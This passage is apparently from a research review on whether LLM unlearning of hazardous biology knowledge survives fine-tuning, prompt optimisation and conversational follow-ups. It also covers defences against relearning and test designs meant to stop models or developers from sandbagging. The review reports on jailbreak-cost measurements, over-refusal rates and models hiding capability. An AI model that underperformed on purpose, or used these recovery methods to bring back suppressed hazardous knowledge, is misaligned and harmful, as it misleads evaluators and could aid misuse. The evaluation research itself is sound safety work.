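Their solution is to train on some of the unlearned facts and test on others. One dataset consists of the years in which major 20th-century events took place. The researchers randomly divide these facts into five groups of 157 and apply unlearning to all five. They then fine-tune the model on four groups (628 facts) and test it on the fifth.

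The facts must be independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone work out the rest. For example, knowing the year of one event is almost no help in working out the year of another. If the model can date the 157 events it was not retrained on, it must have learned those dates in its original training, and the unlearning did not remove them from the weights. Retraining on the other 628 events only restored the model's tendency or ability to use those dates.

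Deeb and Roger also define what complete removal would mean. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If history had gone differently and the right answer were 1949, a model that had truly lost the fact should end up with weights that are no different in any predictable way. Let *θ* be the weights before unlearning, *U*(*θ*) the weights afterwards and *Y* the right answer. Removal is complete if

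*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that *I* is well above zero, while accuracy near chance only suggests that it is low.

The published version of WMDP doesn't meet the independence condition, because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test skills, so the researchers used a filtered version. They also used MMLU, training on four broad categories of subjects and testing on a fifth.

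They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. They considered only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep, which excludes broken ones. The measure of success was

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

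with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate needs a correction for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on a four-choice test, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 61.6% after retraining. Corrected for guessing, these scores fall to 60% and about 49%, so the unlearned model has recovered about 81% of the knowledge. A model that had lost everything would score 25% by guessing and still have a recovery rate of 36%. The true recovery is therefore somewhat lower than 88%, but far higher than it would be if the knowledge had been erased.

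The researchers also chose the training settings that gave the best results on the held-out facts, which may raise the rate slightly.

A fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random birthdays, so the researchers had to fine-tune the model on these facts before trying to remove them. They conclude that tests on facts taught this way may overestimate how robust unlearning is. TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, also relies on facts added by fine-tuning, so a good result on it is limited evidence that unlearning would remove hazardous knowledge learned during a model's main training.

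### Recovery by prompting

Some attempts at recovery used only prompts. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write and repeatedly improve prompts for an unlearned model. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned by a different method, on 100 of WMDP's biology questions.

With the plain questions, the six versions scored between 21% and 32%. With the evolved prompts, the success rate ranged from 31% to 93%, and was highest for the version trained to say it doesn't know. Drawing 1,000 answers to each question without improving the prompt got that version to only 66%.

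These figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. The search could try more than 4,000 prompts per question, and the model writing them was given the right answer and the unlearned model's probability of choosing each option. With that much help, it might steer even a model without the relevant knowledge towards a particular letter. Running the same search for prompts that produce a chosen wrong answer would show how much of the success comes from steering.

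Models unlearned with the two most resistant methods, gradient difference and SimNPO, reached only 31% and 33%. Blind guessing on 100 questions usually gives between about 17% and 33%, so the search may have recovered nothing from either. The knowledge may still have been there, since in separate tests on a closely related Llama model, fine-tuning restored the biology scores of versions unlearned with SimNPO.

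Rybak and colleagues found that the speed of relearning only weakly predicted whether prompts would succeed. This finding and that of Che and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Fine-tuning can set a rough upper limit on what prompts will recover without showing for which models prompts will come close to that limit.

A user may not need an optimised prompt to recover unlearned knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models WMDP questions and followed up the way an ordinary user might. In one condition, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without indicating whether it was right. In another, they told the model when it was wrong and removed its first answer from the options. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the second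 and third rows, Pan and Wang combined the unlearning method with ordinary training on text the model should keep.

| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | After removal of a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% |
| NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

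The scores in the last column look high partly because guessing alone would give 50%. A guesser gets a quarter of the questions right on the first attempt and a third of the rest on the second, which adds another 25 points. RMU's 53.8% is therefore barely above guessing. The gradient ascent model, however, got 66.8% of its second attempts right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. After correcting for guesses, this means it had retained the answers to about half of the questions it first got wrong.

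Asking the model to reconsider is the fairer test because it gives the model no information about the answer. This roughly doubled the scores of the gradient ascent and NPO models, which had shown no sign of the knowledge before the request. The effect was much smaller on Zephyr-7B, where the NPO model's score rose from 25.5% to 36.6%.

Earlier conversation could also recover unlearned knowledge. Pan and Wang had a simulated user discuss several questions with the model before asking the test question. With the Llama models, accuracy rose even when the earlier questions were open-ended and came from an unrelated field.

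RMU held up well in the follow-up tests, partly because the model had become unresponsive. When Pan and Wang told it that an answer was wrong, it changed that answer only 17.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the original model. They interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper erasure. Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning results support this interpretation, since they recovered most of the knowledge RMU had hidden, which conversational tests alone would have missed.

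### How much fine-tuning it takes

Whether further training recovers unlearned knowledge depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and an unlearning method can look robust when it has hardly been tested.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) fine-tuned protected models at five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. Fine-tuning stopped when a model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows some of the results at the lowest and highest rates. TAR is a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and ELM is another unlearning method. The last row shows a separate model whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its training data.

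| Model | Score before fine-tuning | At the lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 48.2% | Passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | Passed 60% after 120 steps | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | No result | 126 |

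TAR appears to work extremely well at the lowest learning rate, where the model's score rose by less than two points in 510 steps. At the next rate up, the score passed 60% after about 126 steps. Every existing method that Rosati and colleagues tested failed once they varied the rate. This result casts doubt on earlier claims of robustness as well as on the methods. An attacker can try several learning rates, so a defence that works at only one of them offers little protection.

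The first row suggests that not all of this was recovery. The ordinary Llama model had undergone no unlearning, yet it also improved, from 48.2% to more than 60%. The fine-tuning must have taught it some biology or made it better at answering the questions, and presumably did the same for the unlearned models. A better measure of what unlearning achieved is the number of extra steps the attacker needed. At the highest rate, RMU added about 13 steps and TAR about 56.

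The scores before fine-tuning are a poor guide to durability. A benchmark that treats lower scores as safer would rank ELM first in this table and the filtered model last among the protected models. But ELM took 20 fine-tuning steps to pass 60%, and the filtered model took more than six times as many. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the filtered model is not a Llama model and may learn more slowly for other reasons. Even so, a ranking by score could badly mislead someone choosing between safeguards.

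### Recovery, teaching and repair

In their TRIAGE evaluation, Ataee and Triantafillou sorted unlearning methods by what the methods changed inside a model. They also tested relearning by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set, with the same settings. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.8% on WMDP's biology questions and 65.7% on general knowledge before unlearning.

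| Unlearning method | Biology, before and after relearning | General knowledge, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, which had changed almost nothing | 69.8% → 70.5% | 65.7% → 66.5% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

ATU provides the baseline that most relearning tests lack. Its unlearning failed, so the model still had its original knowledge. The 50 documents raised that model's biology score by less than one point, so they taught very little that the original model didn't know. The same documents raised the RMU model's score by 36.5 points, almost exactly to its level before unlearning.

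The size of the gain supports the same conclusion. RMU's improvement amounts to about 464 of the 1,273 biology questions, so if the documents had taught the answers, each would have had to supply more than nine on average. The documents may have taught some answers directly, because the biology forget set includes papers used to write the test, but hidden knowledge explains the results much better.

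The gradient ascent model's biology score didn't recover at all, but the model had also lost nearly all of its general knowledge. Its resistance came from that damage, so the biology scores alone could make it look like the most robust model. Unless the judges also checked that the model still worked, a broken model could win a prize for resisting relearning, just as it could win one for a low WMDP score.

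The opposite mistake is to treat a general repair of the model as the recovery of one hidden subject. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had broken, and its hazardous-knowledge score rose by 16.5 points on average across biology and cybersecurity. Its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5% at the same time, because the fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model. The hazardous knowledge was still there after the damage, but it had not been specifically suppressed.

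These results come from attacks of a single strength. Ataee and Triantafillou expect a stronger attack to recover more from every model, so a small gain in their test doesn't show that little knowledge was left. Their largest model, Qwen3-32B, also gained almost nothing in most cases, but only because most of the unlearning methods had failed to lower its score.

### Defences that slow relearning

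Some defences try to make hazardous knowledge hard to relearn even if it remains in the model. Many work by changing how the model responds to training. Suppose that *x* is the distance between one weight and its best value for a harmful task, and that the error is *Lx*²/2, where *L* measures how sharply the error curves. One training step with learning rate *η* changes the distance to

(1 − *ηL*)*x*

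With *L* = 1 and *η* = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the distance, so the distance halves in about seven steps. If a defender raises *L* to 10,000 in another direction, the same learning rate multiplies the distance there by −999 at each step, and training diverges. To keep training stable, the attacker has to cut the rate below 0.0002. At a rate of 0.0001, halving the distance in the original direction takes about 6,900 steps.

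Nguyen, Le and colleagues argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) that such differences in curvature are not enough, because an attacker can still make fast progress wherever the error slopes steeply. Their method, BECON, also flattens the slope around the released model, so the first steps of harmful training achieve little.

One study compared two versions of Zephyr-7B, one unlearned with NPO alone and the other with NPO plus BECON. It measured unlearning effectiveness as 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. After the models relearned on 60 samples, effectiveness was 0.37 for NPO alone and 0.64 with BECON.

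The model's accuracy ended at 63% with NPO alone, about what Zephyr scored before any unlearning, and at 36% with BECON. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 51% and 15%. In another test, three passes through the relearning data lowered NPO's effectiveness from 0.74 to 0.49 and left BECON's at 0.74. The figures are averages over three runs.

However, the relearning tests covered a narrow range of attacks. They used one model, one subject and one learning rate, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data that the unlearning had targeted. TAR also looked almost perfect at one learning rate in the tests by Rosati and colleagues, and the unlearning experiment doesn't rule out that BECON's result could be just as fragile.

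Nguyen and colleagues varied the attack in a related experiment, fine-tuning a protected Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests. The share of harmful responses rose from 1% after 5 passes through the data to 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100, close to the roughly 55% for two older defences. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The protection also had side effects, including a 4.6-point drop on a test of school science.

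Rosati and colleagues proposed a defence, SpecDef, which greatly increases the curvature in a few layers and adds compensating layers to keep the model's answers the same. They applied it to the ELM model, which had relearned in only 20 steps without it. With a strong enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate they tried before it could relearn the biology. Three more sophisticated training methods also failed to recover the knowledge.

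SpecDef is the strongest of these defences against an attacker who doesn't know about it. But it makes hidden knowledge harder to recover without erasing it, and Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo the defence by making the model larger. The effort required grows only with the logarithm of the defender's setting, so raising that setting from 10,000 to 100 million just doubles it. They argue that the same limit applies to any defence that works by slowing down training. Such a defence may still stop careless users or unskilled attackers, and a developer could reasonably use it for that, but it would not justify claiming that the model lacks the knowledge.

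### Models that were never taught the material

A developer can avoid hidden knowledge by keeping hazardous text out of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. They reported that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times better than existing methods applied after training, and the filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

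The filtered model in the table by Rosati and colleagues is one of these. At the highest learning rate, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, far sooner than the figure of 10,000 steps might suggest. At the next rate down, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. The two studies used different training set-ups, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the later result shows that filtering can't be treated as a fixed barrier and that varying the learning rate matters here too.

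A rising score also means something different for a filtered model. If the filter worked, the model has no old knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to train it on the subject. This requires suitable documents, which already contain much of the information the model could then provide. The initial score of 40.8% shows that the model could already identify some correct answers, about 21% of them after correcting for guessing. Some hazardous text may have passed the filter, or general biology may have been enough to rule out some wrong options.

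Filtering has to happen before training, so it is expensive for a developer that already has a finished model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) offers a cheaper alternative. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has undergone unlearning, its outputs no longer reveal the hidden knowledge, so a student that starts with random weights cannot learn it.

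In one of their experiments, they trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. It learned to give nearly the same answers, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. Two models can therefore get similar test scores even though only one of them lacks the ability. The ability was harder to recover when the imitating model started from random weights.

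Training a student from scratch still takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly randomised. More randomness made the result more robust but required more computation for training. At the strongest setting, the student was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and training it took 60% to 80% as much computation. That result comes from artificial language and arithmetic tasks, but the method also improved robustness on WMDP, a more realistic test.

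Neither approach helps much if the user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A model that scores near chance from memory might therefore do much better when given the right document. An evaluation without documents measures the knowledge stored in the model, so a developer that plans to connect the model to the internet also needs to test it with a search tool.

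### Results by method

The table below brings together the main results. Scores are accuracy on WMDP's biology questions unless the table gives another measure.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, gradient difference, training on wrong answers | Fine-tuning on some facts, testing on others (Deeb and Roger) | Recovery rate of at least 88% |
| Six methods on Llama-3-8B | Automatically improved prompts (Rybak and colleagues) | Success on 31% to 93% of 100 questions |
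| NPO | A request to reconsider (Pan and Wang) | 25.4% → 52.8% on Llama; 25.5% → 36.6% on Zephyr |
| RMU | A request to reconsider (Pan and Wang) | 26.9% → 26.8% on Llama |
| RMU | Fine-tuning on 50 documents (Ataee and Triantafillou) | 32.9% → 69.4%; the original model scored 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Fine-tuning on 50 documents (Ataee and Triantafillou) | No recovery on Llama, because the model was broken; partial repair on Zephyr |
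| TAR | Fine-tuning at several learning rates (Rosati and colleagues) | 30.7% after 510 steps at the lowest rate; above 60% after 66 steps at the highest |
| NPO with BECON | Fine-tuning on 60 samples at one learning rate (Nguyen and colleagues) | 36%, compared with 63% for NPO alone |
| ELM with SpecDef | Fine-tuning at several learning rates (Rosati and colleagues) | The model broke before relearning; an informed attacker can undo the defence |
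| Filtered training data | Fine-tuning at the highest learning rate (Rosati and colleagues) | 40.8% → above 60% after 126 steps |
| Distillation after unlearning | Fine-tuning on artificial tasks (Lee and colleagues) | At the strongest setting, as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data |

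## Proposals for tests that do not reward underperformance

A developer can get a low score on a dangerous-knowledge test without removing much of the knowledge. Researchers and regulators have proposed several changes to how developers test models and report the results. The value of each proposal depends on how much a developer would still gain from a misleadingly low score. For example, cutting one of the six scores on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index from 80 to 20 improves a model's overall score by 10 points, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

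### Separate scores for capability and safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. The first result shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

They tried the idea on four models from 2024, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough that models usually answer them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and measured how often each model complied.

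| Model | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Bowen and colleagues judged models by both accuracy and compliance, using admittedly arbitrary thresholds of 60% and 20%. Accuracy alone makes o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, and compliance alone makes it look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using both measures let them recommend different precautions for o1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 seemed safe to offer online as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure.

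Reporting capability and safeguard scores separately keeps refusals from being mistaken for ignorance. If refusals caused the fall from 80 to 20 in the index example, the capability score would stay at 80 and only the safeguard score would improve. But a developer could still benefit from a low capability score. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the two models that scored below 60% may be safe even with broader access, and a developer could get a model into that category by hiding its knowledge.

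Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam, its open-weight model, only partly separates refusals from wrong answers. For one biology test, the company reports accuracy, accuracy excluding refusals, and the refusal rate. For three others, including the VCT, it counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a safeguard could still lower the capability score. The company did correct one fault that lowered scores, in which some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template and the software treated their answers as missing.

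Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test, where 33% is enough to beat the median expert. Reflection AI still rated its biological risk as "Limited", because that rating is relative to similar open-weight models, and Beam came eighth of 13 on this test. Under such a rule, a lower score helps a developer even when the model outperforms most experts.

Testing before mitigation also requires a version of the model without safeguards, which would be dangerous if someone stole it. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to such versions under strict security.

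### Direct measurement of safeguards

Another approach is to measure how well a model withholds knowledge rather than how much it has. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Three AI models judge whether each response contains the substance of what the user asked for.

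A wrong answer to a dangerous prompt counts as a failure to refuse, so a model gains nothing by pretending to be ignorant. The harmless prompts show which models get a good safety score by refusing too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest rate, but answered 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the dangerous prompts.

A high refusal rate can hide a serious gap. Sonnet 4.6 failed on about 14 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and the harm depends on which ones. In the four models with the highest refusal rates, a single undisclosed theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on such pass-or-fail rates, which ignore severity.

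Refusal rates also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 had fallen from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 had barely changed. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from Google's service rather than the model's own replies. A developer could therefore tighten a filter for a test and loosen it afterwards, although nothing suggests that any did. Developers with access to the prompts could also train on them, so SecureBio, which built BioTIER, keeps a separate hidden set to detect this.

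Unlike BioTIER, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) includes jailbreaks. It estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI combined known techniques automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
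|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI published these results in the same month that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. A model can refuse most direct requests and still be cheap to break. The prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and FAR.AI held some attacks back, so a skilled attacker might do better. This measure could also reward models for hiding knowledge again, because a model that responds to jailbreaks with wrong answers will look harder to break if testers count only accurate answers as successful attacks. Testers can avoid this by counting any substantive answer, as BioTIER does.

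Neither measure is much use once a model's weights are public, because attackers can fine-tune away its safeguards, which FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes as brittle. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure applies only to the model as released. For an open-weight model, capability after fine-tuning is a better guide to risk.

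Permissive open models also weaken the protection that closed ones provide. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, though some of those answers may have been wrong. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead in capability.

### Credit for a low score only after elicitation

A regulator could also accept low scores as evidence of safety, but only from developers that have tried hard to raise them. One simple rule, invented here, adds a margin for whatever the test may have missed:

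presumed capability = score + margin

Suppose the margin added to a model's score is 30 points after a plain prompt and 5 after fine-tuning checked by an outsider, and that stronger safeguards are mandatory from a presumed capability of 60. A weak model that scores 40 with a plain prompt has a presumed capability of 70. If fine-tuning raises its score to 50, its presumed capability falls to 55 and it avoids the stronger safeguards, so its developer has a reason to test more thoroughly. A model that scores 40 with a plain prompt but has a hidden capability of 80 gains nothing from the low score, because both tests put its presumed capability above 60. In the index example, the 10-point gain would disappear if fine-tuning brought the score back from 20 to 80.

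The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the main parts of such a rule. It requires developers to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and lists fine-tuning as one suitable method without requiring it in every case. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, but the Code lets them choose the size of that margin.

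Under the Code, developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains how they elicited the model's capabilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must compare the risk before mitigation, with the model "fully elicited", to the risk with safeguards in place.

Low scores still bring lighter duties under the Code. Models judged similarly safe are exempt from outside evaluation, and the commitment to protect a model from theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The elicitation rules are the main protection against misuse of these exemptions, so weak enforcement would leave much of the original incentive to underperform in place.

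The Code is also voluntary. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

US rules are less specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their methods but sets no minimum standard for elicitation. It also requires them to describe how they use national and international standards, so a recognised standard on elicitation could gain some force. Outsiders could not check whether the unpublished federal framework required serious elicitation.

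METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU Code and SB 53, sets one cyber threshold at the point where a model, after elicitation, can solve half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer that has tested its model only with a plain prompt therefore can't properly claim that the model is below the threshold.

This kind of elicitation is expensive, and a small developer that could not afford it might face requirements its model did not need. It can also produce a more dangerous model, as it did when OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking. A developer could also spend a large budget on methods it expected to fail, though a regulator could make this harder by asking it to show that the same methods unlock a password-locked copy of the model.

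### Controlled trials of how much a model helps people

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but the danger depends on what people can do with its help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this "uplift" as

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

where both groups also have ordinary tools such as a search engine. A third condition tests the model alone, which shows whether people are failing to use abilities that it has.

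The largest laboratory trial described here ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 novices attempted tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The share who completed the workflow was 5.2% with AI models and 6.6% with only the internet, which gives *U* = 0.79. The difference was not statistically significant.

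These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would almost certainly detect a fivefold increase over 6.6%, but would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on the whole workflow, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want researchers to test whether an effect is small enough to be acceptable, instead of treating a non-significant result as proof of safety.

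How much AI models help novices depends heavily on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Knowing what to do evidently does not make a novice good at laboratory work.

Trials don't remove the reward for underperformance, because a developer would still prefer a low result. It could get one by recruiting participants who use the model badly, leaving refusals switched on or giving the control group unusually good help. Some under-elicitation is unintentional. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images could have helped them diagnose failing experiments. A model could also withhold help from participants, but might find a trial harder to recognise than a multiple-choice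 test, since people ask ordinary questions over several weeks.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its organisers (METR, 2026). That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Staff and time were bigger obstacles, because the trial took four people more than a year and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The organiser suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark results predict real uplift well. This would suit closed models better than open-weight ones, because developers can tighten a closed model's safeguards after a bad result but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

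Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to forecast uplift for new models, and running human trials as spot checks or when the forecast is high. That would save time, but a model that underperformed on the benchmarks would get a low forecast and might avoid a trial. So the forecast would need to use scores obtained after serious elicitation.

Researchers running these trials also can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks, and give an *R*² above 0.25 as an example threshold. A task that only just met this threshold would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

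### Outside evaluators and unannounced questions

Outside evaluators gain less from a low score than the developer does, provided that their future access doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. The EU's Code addresses this dependence by requiring developers to give independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers also must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe are also exempt from these requirements.

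The Code calls for evaluators to have adequate access to a model before release. This may include access to the model's internal activations and the gradients used in training. Such access helps evaluators run probes or fine-tune the model, but it creates more ways for secrets or weights to leak. The Code therefore lets developers consider security when deciding how much access is adequate.

Unannounced questions prevent a developer from preparing a model to fail a particular test. If a model scores 40% on 300 public questions and 60% on 300 new questions of equal difficulty, the developer may have trained it to miss the public questions, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points. On an ordinary benchmark, training on the test usually makes the model do better on the public questions than on new ones.

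New questions alone would not expose a model that underperforms on a whole subject, as van der Weij and colleagues' password-locked models did. Such a model might score 40% on both sets of questions. The evaluator would also have to fine-tune the model to uncover the hidden knowledge. If fine-tuning raised the score from 20 to 80 in the index example, the developer would lose its 10 points, provided the index used the evaluator's result.

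Good questions are expensive to write, and using new ones each time makes it harder to compare models. Questions can also stop being secret after one use, because an evaluator who tests a closed model usually has to send them to the developer's servers. The Code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' permission, but an evaluator may be unable to check compliance. Testing on computers that the developer does not control would protect the questions better, though the developer would then have to trust someone else with the model's weights.
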